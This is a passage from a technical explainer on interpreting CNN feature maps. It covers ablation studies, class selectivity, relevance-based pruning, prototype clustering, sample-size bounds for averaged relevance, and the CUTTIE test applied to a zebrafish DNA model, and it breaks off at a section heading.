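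Most experiments measure accuracy instead of the class score, and accuracy also depends on the competing classes. In the first cat image, removing map 1 lowers the cat score from 4 to 0 and raises the truck score from 1 to 3, so the network now classifies the image as a truck. Map 1 was both raising the cat score and lowering the truck score, but the cat row records only the first effect. A map that only lowered the truck score would have no relevance for "cat", yet removing it could cause the network to classify cats as trucks. A class can therefore lose accuracy when we remove a map that is not on its list, even if the relevance scores are correct.

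### Removing one filter at a time

Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017), in *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, measure how much accuracy each class loses when they remove a single filter. For class *c* and filter *i* in layer *L*, the loss is:

$$\mathrm{CAR}^c(i,L) = \mathrm{acc}_c(\text{full network}) - \mathrm{acc}_c(\text{network without filter } i)$$

They rank all 1,000 ImageNet classes by their loss after removing each of three important filters in the fifth layer of AlexNet. One filter responds to smooth elliptical curves. Removing it did the most harm to classes like steep arch bridge and soup bowl, and the least to classes like mailbag and altar. Removing another did the most harm to classes containing shapes like an insect or a bird's head. The third mattered most for classes of long, single tools, particularly musical instruments such as the oboe and the banjo.

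The accuracy losses agree with the pictures that activate each filter, which is encouraging because the two are separate kinds of evidence. But the evidence covers only three selected filters, people judged the agreement by eye, and there is no comparison with random filters or random damage.

Chance alone can produce a list of classes that lose a lot of accuracy when a filter is removed. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. Suppose the network classified all of them correctly, and removing a filter made it fail on a random 2 per cent, regardless of class. The average class would lose one photograph, but about three of the 1,000 classes would lose five or more, a drop in accuracy of at least 10 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a list full of musical instruments, but it could explain a list of classes with less in common.

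Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a larger version of this test with better controls. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene with 200 validation images per class. One filter in the network's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

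Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over so many classes. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the filters lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point but lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes, the largest loss in any one class would be above zero even after arbitrary damage to the layer. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the maps in the layer. They rotated the axes of the activation space, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. The largest loss was greater after removing a single feature map than after removing a random direction, in both AlexNet and ResNet-18. This supports using feature maps as the columns of a class table, since their effects are more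 class-specific than those of arbitrary mixtures.

They also tried to predict which class is hurt most by removing a given filter. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights, fitted a simple classifier to the filters of three and tested it on those of the other two. Using a filter's activation on each class, the classifier predicted the worst-hit class correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes. Activation therefore contains a good deal of information about a filter's role, but usually not enough to identify the class that depends on it most.

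Removing each feature map in turn would also be a good test of the relevance-score matrix. It would give a table of losses with the same rows and columns, so one could check whether the class with the highest relevance score in each column also has the largest loss. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this would take little compute because each removal requires recomputing only the pooling and fully connected layers.

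### The dispute over class-selective units

Zhou and colleagues were responding to Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), who argued in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that units tuned to one class are no more important than others. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, *μ*<sub>max</sub>, with its average activation for all the other classes, *μ*<sub>−max</sub>:

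$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A feature map's selectivity index is computed from its activation, averaged over all positions. The index is the difference between the highest class average and the mean of the other class averages, divided by their sum. It is 0 if the map responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the small network, map 2 has an average activation of 2.5 for dogs, 1.5 for cats and 0.5 for trucks. The mean for cats and trucks is 1, so the map's selectivity is (2.5 − 1)/(2.5 + 1) = 0.43.

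Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured the increase in test loss, which reflects error over all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective maps tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet also showed no advantage for selective maps. They suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand a network.

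The results of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with these measurements. They too found that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but hurt the worst-hit class more, as expected if a selective unit serves one class and a less selective unit serves many. Overall accuracy loss doesn't measure the effect on a single class, so the study by Morcos and colleagues is weak evidence against class-specific relevance. In 2020, Bau and colleagues similarly found that removing the units most important to a class in a VGG-16 trained on scenes reduced accuracy on that class far more than overall accuracy.

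Selectivity also differs from relevance. Suppose a map has an activation of 1 on every photograph, a weight of 5 for "truck" and a weight of 0 for every other class. Its selectivity is 0, but removing it would lower every truck score by 5 and make the network miss many trucks. A map that responds only to trucks has a selectivity of 1 even if removing it would not change any class score.

Removing a unit can show whether a trained network uses it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective to raise or lower selectivity while the network learned. According to the summary in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), lowering selectivity did little harm to the test accuracy of CNNs and sometimes improved it,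 while raising selectivity harmed accuracy significantly.

This AlexNet loses 15 points when its bed filter is removed, even though another network might recognise bedrooms just as well without one. So if the aim is to explain a particular trained network, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes too far in concluding that examining class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding networks. Selectivity may also matter during learning, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that suppressing it in the early epochs impairs learning.

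The way a network was trained also affects how much each class depends on single maps. Batch normalisation rescales each map's activations using their average and spread. Morcos and colleagues found that it lowered the selectivity of feature maps, and Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the damage to the worst-hit class when a map was removed. A table for one network may therefore be a poor guide to another network of the same design.

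### Removing groups of maps

A class's list usually contains many maps, so a test can remove several at once. Zhou and colleagues did this for each scene class, removing at each step the filter whose loss lowered that class's accuracy the most. Removing the first five filters lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random filters had almost no effect. They selected the filters using the same accuracy that they reported, which exaggerates the drop. But removing random filters had so little effect that selection is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

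Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, chose their features without removing anything first. They summarised each image by the strength of every filter's response and looked for a small set of filters whose weighted sum predicts each class. If *X* contains the responses, *L* the class labels and *w<sub>j</sub>* the weights for class *j*, they solve:

$$\min_W \lVert X^{\top}W - L^{\top}\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j\rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } j$$

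The limit *μ* on the total size of the weights forces most of them to zero, and the filters with nonzero weights are selected. With *μ* set to 10, the number of selected features ranged from 28 to 248, depending on the dataset and on whether fully connected layers were included.

Oramas and colleagues then set these features to zero and compared the result with that of removing random features from the same layers. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more on handwritten digits, fashion photographs, ImageNet and a set of cat photographs. Matching the layers is important because Morcos and colleagues found that removing features from early layers does more damage than removing them from later ones. A method could otherwise beat random selection just by choosing early layers.

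This experiment shows that the network uses the selected features, which the weighted sum alone could not show. But Oramas and colleagues report only the average accuracy over all classes, so the experiment does not test whether the filters chosen for one class matter more to that class than to others. The method also selects filters by activation, so its success supports relevance only indirectly.

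Removing random maps is also a fairly weak control, because many feature maps are inactive on a typical photograph and removing those has no effect. A stronger control for "cat" would be to remove the maps on the "dog" list. If this hurt the classification of cats just as much, the cat list would contain important animal features but nothing specific to cats. One could also remove random maps that are about as active on cat photographs as those on the cat list.

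### Reusing the maps in new classifiers

Aketi and colleagues reused the relevant maps instead of removing them. At each of two layers, they trained one linear classifier per class. The classifier for "cat" receives only the top *k* maps from the cat row and estimates the probability that the image shows a cat. The layer's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

If the two layers give different predictions, the system makes no decision and treats the image as a likely error. If they agree and both have high confidence, the system accepts the prediction and skips the rest of the network, which saves computation. If they agree but at least one has low confidence, the rest of the network runs, and its prediction must match theirs.

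For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Aketi and colleagues used layers 7 and 8 with 64 maps per class. The system caught 44 per cent of the network's errors and wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly. A simpler method is to reject any image whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught more errors on every network they compared:

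| Dataset and network | Errors caught by the class-specific classifiers | Errors caught by the softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 44% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 51% | 63% |

In the VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the class-specific classifiers reduced the average amount of arithmetic by a third, while the softmax threshold did not reduce it. The class-specific classifiers were also slightly better at detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool the network.

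Neither result shows that the maps selected with the matrix were the right ones. Aketi and colleagues report that a conventional classifier trained on all of a layer's maps was no better at detecting errors, which suggests that this task did not need the discarded maps. But they do not compare the top 64 maps with 64 random ones. In a standard VGG-16, layers 7 and 8 have 256 and 512 maps, so 64 random maps would be a quarter of one layer and an eighth of the other. Agrawal and colleagues found that information about most classes is spread over many filters, so random maps might do quite well.

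A comparison with random maps would also need equal rates of false alarms. The system detects errors mainly through disagreement between classifiers, and poor classifiers disagree often, so it could catch more errors with bad maps just by rejecting more predictions, right or wrong. Similarly, raising *k* from 64 to 128 maps lowered false alarms from 6.2 to 4.6 per cent but also lowered the share of errors caught by about 5 percentage points. A more direct test would measure how well each classifier recognises its class with its own 64 maps, with 64 random maps and with the maps chosen for another class.

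Even if the relevant maps did best in all of these comparisons, the new classifiers might rely on information that the original network doesn't use. Removing maps is therefore the better test of what drives the original network's decisions.

### Pruning for all classes at once

Pruning removes filters to make a network smaller, so it also tests the effect of removing feature maps on a large scale. Aketi and Raghunathan removed the least relevant feature maps at intervals during training. On CIFAR-10, removing 90.5 per cent of the parameters (weights and biases) in a VGG-16 lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. Removing 58.8 per cent in a ResNet-110 lowered it by 0.01 points, and removing 24.7 per cent in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet lowered it by 1.5 points.

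These are good results for compression, but the score combines all the classes, so they are weak evidence about any single class. The network also continued to train after each removal, so the remaining maps could compensate for the missing ones. The experiment has no comparison with removing the same number of maps at random.

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, made that comparison for several other scores. They pruned a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet one layer at a time, starting from the last convolutional layer, with further training (fine-tuning) after each layer and at the end. In a separate experiment they kept only 52 of the 1,000 classes and fine-tuned on images of those. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing a quarter, half and three-quarters of the filters in each layer:

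| Filters chosen by | 1,000 classes | 52 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 65.0, 56.9, 41.5 | 85.9, 82.0, 69.2 |
| Size of the weights | 66.7, 59.3, 43.6 | 86.7, 82.3, 72.9 |
| Gradient, averaged over all images | 63.6, 54.3, 37.9 | 84.9, 79.3, 63.4 |
| Gradient, averaged over images of the 52 classes | not tested | 85.7, 79.5, 65.5 |

Removing filters at random worked about as well as removing them by most of the scores, and better than using some of them. When Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned the half-sized network on the full training set, random pruning reached 67.0 per cent and pruning by weight size 67.6. They conclude that pruned networks recover because the remaining filters adapt, whichever filters were removed. A longer version, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, extends the comparison to image segmentation, where a pruned network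 sometimes did better than the original.

Of these scores, the gradient score for the 52 classes is the closest to a class-specific importance score, and it did worse than chance at all three levels. This does not refute relevance, because the gradient score measures how sensitive the network's error is to a filter, not how much the filter contributes to a class score. But it shows that a plausible class-specific score can fail to beat chance, so a claim that relevance works better needs a random baseline.

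### Pruning for chosen classes

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, tested relevance itself, computed with the z+ rule. They started the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the true class, summed each filter's relevance, removed the lowest-ranked 5 per cent of filters and repeated the calculation on the smaller network.

With fine-tuning after each step, scoring filters by relevance had only a modest advantage in VGG-16. On five datasets, accuracy was 0.1 to 2.5 points higher than with the best alternative. The alternatives scored filters by their weights, their gradients or an estimate of how much the error would change without them. Mittal and colleagues' results would lead one to expect such small differences.

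The experiments without fine-tuning are more informative, because the remaining filters can't adapt. Yeom and colleagues chose three ImageNet classes at random, deleted the outputs for the other 997 and calculated relevance from only ten images per class. They repeated this with 20 random selections. At the pruning level where relevance had its largest advantage, it was ahead by:

| Alternative score | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
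|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 27.1 points | 48.3 points | 30.2 points |
| Gradient | 28.0 points | 63.6 points | 54.5 points |
| Estimated change in error | 9.6 points | 61.8 points | 51.8 points |

This is much better evidence that relevance identifies the filters a few chosen classes need. Yeom and colleagues did not report a random baseline either, but Mittal and colleagues provide an indirect one. They found that, even before fine-tuning, pruning at random did no more damage than pruning by the other scores, except in the first four layers, where pruning by weight size did less damage. If that also holds under Yeom and colleagues' procedure, pruning by relevance would beat random pruning by a wide margin.

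Yeom and colleagues tested the pruned networks only on the classes they had kept, so the retained filters could be useful for most other classes too. One could check this by pruning for cats and dogs, keeping the output for trucks, and measuring whether the network became much worse at recognising trucks. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the class being explained from the effect of the photographs used. Sixt and colleagues showed that the z+ rule loses much of the information about the explained class, so the method may succeed mainly by keeping the filters that respond strongly to photographs of the chosen classes.

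Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, found that repeated pruning by relevance can further harm a class that has started to lose accuracy. Less signal reaches that class's output, so the filters that support it receive less relevance and become more likely to be pruned in the next round. In their two-class experiments, earlier relevance-based methods often produced a network that predicted only one class.

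Their remedy is to check the accuracy *A<sub>c</sub>* of every class after each round, using the harmonic mean:

$$A = \frac{|C|}{\sum_{c \in C} 1/A_c}$$

Here |*C*| is the number of classes. The harmonic mean falls when the class accuracies become unequal. It is 0.90 for two accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 for accuracies of 1.00 and 0.80, and it is defined as 0 if any class has an accuracy of zero. If *A* drops, the program undoes the step and removes half as many filters. If removing even one filter lowers *A*, the program tests removing up to ten of the least relevant filters, one at a time, and removes the one whose loss does the least harm.

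Yasui and colleagues kept two random ImageNet classes, with 30 images each, and pruned up to 95 per cent of the filters without fine-tuning. They report the average accuracy over the whole range of pruning levels, in five trials:

| Filters ranked by | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.362 |
| Relevance, calculated once | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
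| Relevance, recalculated each round | 0.749 | 0.751 | 0.796 |
| Relevance with accuracy checks | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.870 |

Pruning by relevance again worked far better than pruning by weight size. But when Yasui and colleagues added the accuracy checks to pruning by weight size, its score in VGG-16 rose from 0.429 to 0.812, not far below the 0.864 for relevance with the same checks. Directly measuring how pruning affects each class can therefore make up for much of the weakness of a poor ranking. The checks also improved pruning by relevance, which shows that a low relevance score does not guarantee that a filter can be removed without harming the class.

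### Maps that stand in for one another

Removal tests can miss an important map if another map can take its place. Suppose two maps, A and B, each have an activation of 5. The class score could be the larger of the two activations, so either map is enough for a high score, or the smaller, so both are required. A ReLU network can compute either function.

| Class score | Both maps | Without A | Without B | Without both |
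|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two maps is enough to produce the class score, removing one at a time doesn't lower the score, although together they supply all of it. When the class needs both, removing either one lowers the score from 5 to 0, so the two losses add up to twice the score. Losses from single removals therefore don't have to add up to the class score, whereas relevance divides the score into shares. The two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

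Real networks contain many filters that can substitute for one another. Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed 102 of the 256 filters in AlexNet's second layer, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least, and accuracy fell from 57 to 54 per cent. When they sorted the filters by eye into groups with similar patterns, they found that the procedure tended to leave at least one filter in each group.

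Yeom and colleagues found something similar in small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons. They removed 1,000 neurons, chosen either by relevance or by the size of their weights, and both methods preserved the learned decision boundary well. Yet the first 250 neurons removed by each method overlapped by only 0.2 to 10 per cent on the three datasets. Different sets of neurons can thus be dispensable in the same network, so removing a map without harm does not show that the network wasn't using it.

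Training can encourage a network to substitute some feature maps for others. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the maps in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single map from that layer did much less harm to the worst-hit class than it did without dropout, but removing one from the layer below did more. A class may therefore still depend on particular features even when removing single maps from one layer seems harmless.

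Removing maps in groups reduces this problem. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes an earlier study in which removing selective units one at a time suggested they were unimportant, but removing them together suggested they were beneficial. However, the more maps we remove, the less the remaining network resembles the one we wanted to explain.

### What to put in place of a removed map

Removing a map means replacing its activations with other values, usually zeros. This can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. If a map is active on every photograph, setting it to zero may cause errors that have little to do with the information it normally carries.

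An alternative is to replace the map with its average over many images, which keeps its usual level but removes everything specific to the image. In the small network, map 1 has an average activation of 1.67 over all three classes. The two replacements lower the true class's score by very different amounts:

| Replacement for map 1 | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Average activation | 1.67 | −0.17 | 0.67 |

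Replacing map 1 with zero seems to help the network recognise trucks, but replacing it with its average makes recognition worse. This is because map 1 counts against "truck" and truck photographs activate it less than other photographs do. Replacing a map with its average can therefore reveal that a class depends on a feature being weak or absent, which relevance and replacement with zero both miss. Like centred relevance, this method compares a class with the average class.

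Replacing a feature map with its average can disrupt a CNN more than replacing it with zeros. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did significantly more damage in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, even with a separate average for each position in a map. A likely reason is that ReLU makes zeros common, so later layers were trained with many zeros in their input, while an average map is a faint blur that no real photograph produces.

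Trying to set a map to zero can leave it active. Zhou and colleagues set a filter's weights and bias to zero, while Morcos and colleagues set its activations to zero. The two methods are equivalent if only a ReLU follows the filter. If batch normalisation comes next, it can turn the zeros into another constant, which leaves the map active at the same level for every image. Setting the map to zero after the normalisation and the ReLU ensures that it is off.

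## What a class average hides and why it does not name a feature

A feature map can pass every removal test while its entry in the relevance-score matrix still gives a false picture of the class, because the entry is an average. Take again a class in which half of the photographs depend entirely on one map, A, and the other half on another, B. Both maps then have an average relevance of 0.5, although no photograph has that pattern. A class whose photographs all draw equally on the two maps has the same row:

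| | Separate groups: maps A and B | Shared evidence: maps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the photographs | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second half of the photographs | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. It distinguishes these two classes and takes very little computation, so it is worth storing alongside the averages. But it can't show which maps are relevant in the same photographs. If four maps each supply half of the relevance in half of the photographs, map A might always be paired with map B, or always with map C. Each map's average and standard deviation would be 0.25 in both cases. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the photographs' complete lists of relevance scores.

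### Groups of photographs within a class

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average heatmap highlighted only the centre of the picture. Averages of feature maps don't depend on position in this way, but the ship row would still mix evidence the network uses for different ships.

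Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar heatmaps. Gaps between the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix indicate how clearly the groups separate. The researchers applied the method to an older, non-neural classifier trained on Pascal VOC. The horse pictures fell into four groups. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and in the remaining two on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture.

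About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". If the tag supplied all the relevance in the tagged pictures and none in the others, its average share of the relevance would be about 0.2. It would look like a minor feature of horses, even though it would be the whole basis for about a fifth of the decisions.

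The tag produced two groups because heatmaps depend on position, and the tag is in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Summing relevance over each feature map discards position, so clustering those sums would probably put all the tagged pictures together. This makes the sums better suited to finding out which features a network uses.

The method also exposed a fault in a neural network trained on the same photographs. This network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the pictures. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". People had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this.

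### Several prototypes instead of one average

Dreyer and colleagues group photographs by the relevance of their feature maps. Their class prototypes, which appeared earlier with one per class, can also come in sets. Let *ν* be a photograph's list of relevance scores. They describe the photographs of a class with a mixture of *K* bell-shaped distributions:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i = 1$$

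Each centre *μ<sub>i</sub>* is a prototype, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the share of photographs that belong to it, and the covariance matrix *Σ<sub>i</sub>* describes how the scores vary around it. At the best fit, the weighted average of the prototypes, ∑*λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i</sub>*, equals the class's row in the relevance-score matrix. In the example with separate groups, the prototypes would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of 0.5.

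In ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues found separate prototypes for different types of hen, for polar bears in different habitats and for flamingos standing in water. Some prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages. Others revealed shortcuts, including dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences.

The most characteristic feature of the prototype for the class "carton" was a Chinese watermark across the picture. In a cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons, the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". These photographs first appeared as outliers, and they got their own prototype when the researchers allowed more prototypes. In the carton row of a relevance-score matrix, the cat features would have only a small positive average.

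Subtracting the prototype from a single photograph's relevance scores shows which features the network used more or less than usual. For one photograph of a flamingo, the network relied more on water and less on red than usual.

To test whether the scores can separate known groups, Dreyer and colleagues took eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and computed one prototype for each. They then assigned new photographs to the most likely prototype. The table gives the percentage assigned correctly, averaged over several layers:

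| Scores used | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, ε rule | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Relevance, mixture of rules | 42.3 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| Highest activation | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |

Relevance separated the groups much better than activation, and the ε rule did better than the mixture. But these groups were different classes, so the backward pass presumably started from a different output for each. Groups within one class share the same output, so they should be harder to separate.

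The analyst also has to choose the number of prototypes. With more prototypes, each one depended on fewer feature maps and new photographs were easier to assign, but the prototypes were less stable when the researchers changed the sample. The covariance matrices are also hard to estimate. With 512 feature maps, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images.

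A clustering program will divide photographs into groups even when the photographs vary smoothly and no real groups exist. Before naming the groups, one should check that they reappear in a separate half of the photographs.

The single average can still be useful despite these results. Dreyer and colleagues switched off the maps ranked highest in a photograph's nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Using more prototypes helped with the first few maps but did not significantly improve the overall result. A single average can therefore rank maps fairly well for most photographs and still miss a minority that the network recognises in another way.

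### How many photographs an average needs

Different photographs would give a slightly different average. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, calculate how large this error can be. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the scores be independent and stay within a known range. If the range has width *r*, the number of scores that keeps the error below *t* with probability 1 − *δ* is:

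$$m = \frac{r^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Under the z+ rule, a backward pass that starts with a relevance of 1 gives every feature map a total between 0 and 1, so *r* = 1. For an error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.0025), or 738 photographs. Other sample sizes give:

| Photographs of the class | Error bound at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.152 |
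| 738 | 0.050 |
| 1,300 | 0.038 |
| 461,000 | 0.002 |

If relevance were spread equally over 512 maps, each would receive about 0.002. The error bound is about 19 times that for a full ImageNet class, and about 78 times for the 80 photographs per class that Aketi and Raghunathan used. Each bound also applies to only one entry at a time. To be 95 per cent confident that all 512 entries in a row have errors below 0.05, the same approach requires 1,986 photographs.

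The αβ rule at α = 2 and β = 1 needs far more, because relevance can grow at every layer. Binder and colleagues show that after *n* layers the range is at most:

$$r = 3 \cdot 4^{\,n-1}$$

Three fully connected layers separate VGG-16's class scores from its last convolutional layer, so the range *r* is 48 there. Keeping the error below 0.05 would take 1.7 million photographs, because the number needed depends on the square of the range. The range can be bounded more tightly. With these settings, the absolute values of the shares a unit passes on add up to at most three times its own relevance, so the range after three layers is at most 27. That still requires about 538,000 photographs, and the number grows exponentially with depth.

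Half a million photographs of cats are usually more than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible and most feature maps vary much less. The usual alternative is the standard error, the measured standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of photographs. The average is within two standard errors of the true value about 95 per cent of the time.

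Map A from the start of this section scores 1 in half of the photographs and 0 in the rest, which is the most that a score between 0 and 1 can vary. With 1,300 photographs, the standard error of its average is 0.014, so the average is accurate to about 0.03. A more typical map might have an average of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Its average over the same photographs would be accurate to about 0.0002, which is enough to distinguish it from a map with an average of 0.003.

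Standard errors are less trustworthy for maps that matter in only a few photographs, because a small sample can miss those photographs. If cats in cartons made up 2 per cent of the carton class, a random sample of 80 photographs would contain none of them about one time in five. The standard error for the cat maps would then be misleadingly close to zero.

Binder and colleagues derived their bounds for an average over many altered copies of one image. The same inequality also applies to photographs of a class if they are independent random draws. Near-duplicates and pictures from the same website are not independent, so they contain less information than the same number of independent photographs.

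Experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images compared how quickly average heatmaps stabilise under different scores. For each image, the researchers made two sets of copies with altered colours, averaged the heatmaps in each set and measured the distance between the averages. With 25 copies per set in ResNet-50, the distance for gradients was 1,247 times that for the z+ rule and 193 times that for the αβ rule at α = 2.

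Most of this difference comes from scale. When the researchers scaled all the averages to the same length, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 0.9. Relative to its size, the z+ average varied less than half as much as the αβ average, which was no steadier than the gradient. This strengthens the case for reporting standard errors with any matrix computed with α = 2.

### Relevance without information about the true class

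Relevance describes how a network computes its output, whether or not the output is right, and averaging over more photographs doesn't change that. If a network treats a border pattern as evidence for "aeroplane", that pattern has high relevance even in photographs where it has nothing to do with aeroplanes.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* introduces a procedure, CUTTIE, that checks relevance against the true answers. For each group of units in a layer, it tests whether their relevance helps to predict the true answer once the relevance of all the other units in the layer is known. With *Y* for the true answer, *S<sub>C</sub>* for the relevance of the group and *S<sub>rest</sub>* for the relevance of the other units, the hypothesis under test is that the group adds nothing:

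$$H_0:\; Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S_C \mid S_{\text{rest}}$$

The symbol in the middle means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". With several classes, the procedure subtracts the average over the classes from both the answers and the scores, much as centred relevance does, so it searches for information about differences between classes.

To carry out the test, the program predicts the true answer from the relevance of the other units and records the error of each prediction. It does the same for the relevance of a unit in the group. It then multiplies the two errors for each input *i*:

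$$T_i = (y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,(s_i - \hat{s}_i)$$

If the unit adds nothing, the two prediction errors are unrelated and their products average about zero. If the true answer tends to be higher than predicted when the unit's relevance is too, the average is positive and the unit contains information that the others lack.

Testing hundreds of units separately would produce many false discoveries by chance. CUTTIE limits the probability of even one false discovery, usually to 5 per cent. It first uses a separate set of inputs to arrange the units in a tree, where units with strongly correlated relevance share a branch. It then tests the whole layer, and splits a group into smaller ones only if the group passes its test. The threshold is stricter for smaller groups. In a layer of 16 units, it is 5 per cent for the whole layer, 2.5 per cent for a group of eight and 0.3 per cent for a single unit.

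The tree is useful for duplicates. Two nearly identical units might both fail when tested separately, because neither adds much to the other. They can pass when tested together, because no other unit contains their information.

### A simulation and a DNA network

The experimenters tried the procedure on artificial DNA sequences, where they knew the right answer. They inserted short patterns, called motifs, at random and built a network with one unit for each of 32 motifs. Half of the motifs affected the true responses, and the network used half of the units, but the two halves only partly overlapped:

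| Units | Motif affects the true response | Network uses the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No |
| 17–24 (shortcuts) | No | Yes |
| 25–32 | No | No |

The comparison method selected the eight units with the highest average relevance, ignoring signs. In almost all of the 200 runs, this selection contained at least one wrong unit. In the illustrated run, five of the eight were shortcuts. CUTTIE kept the probability of any false discovery close to 5 per cent, and with at least 2,000 sequences it found nearly all of the eight correct units.

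The comparison tests relevance on a task where it can do no better than chance. The network gives the same weight to the shortcuts as to the correct units, so all 16 have the same expected relevance. Using relevance to pick the eight correct units therefore has a 1 in 12,870 chance of getting all eight right, and more data doesn't improve the odds. Relevance correctly identified the units that the network uses. It failed only to distinguish the correct units from the shortcuts, which requires the true responses, and these aren't used to calculate relevance.

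CUTTIE had trouble in other versions of the simulation. In one, units 1 to 4 each had a near-duplicate, with a correlation of 0.9 between their motifs. CUTTIE usually found the pairs even in small samples, but needed 4,000 sequences to pick out the single units reliably from their relevance. In another, some shortcut motifs tended to occur with real motifs that the network did not use. Given enough data, CUTTIE selected these shortcuts too. They contained information about the response, so selecting them was not a false discovery, but their motifs did not affect the response.

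The experimenters then applied CUTTIE to a CNN that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 types of embryonic cell. CUTTIE selected 112 of the network's 352 convolutional units, with at most a 2.5 per cent chance of any false discovery. Most of the selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type, while units in the next three layers were often shared by several related types.

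Many of the patterns behind the selected units match known binding sites of proteins that are active in the corresponding cells. For example, a first-layer unit for endoderm, the tissue that forms the gut, matches the binding site of the protein GATA2. The network had received no information about binding sites, so the matches are good independent support. The error guarantee covers only the selection of units, not these matches. The experimenters tested the network on the 1,500 most specific DNA stretches for each cell type, which may have made its units look more specialised than they would on ordinary DNA.

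### What the conditional test establishes

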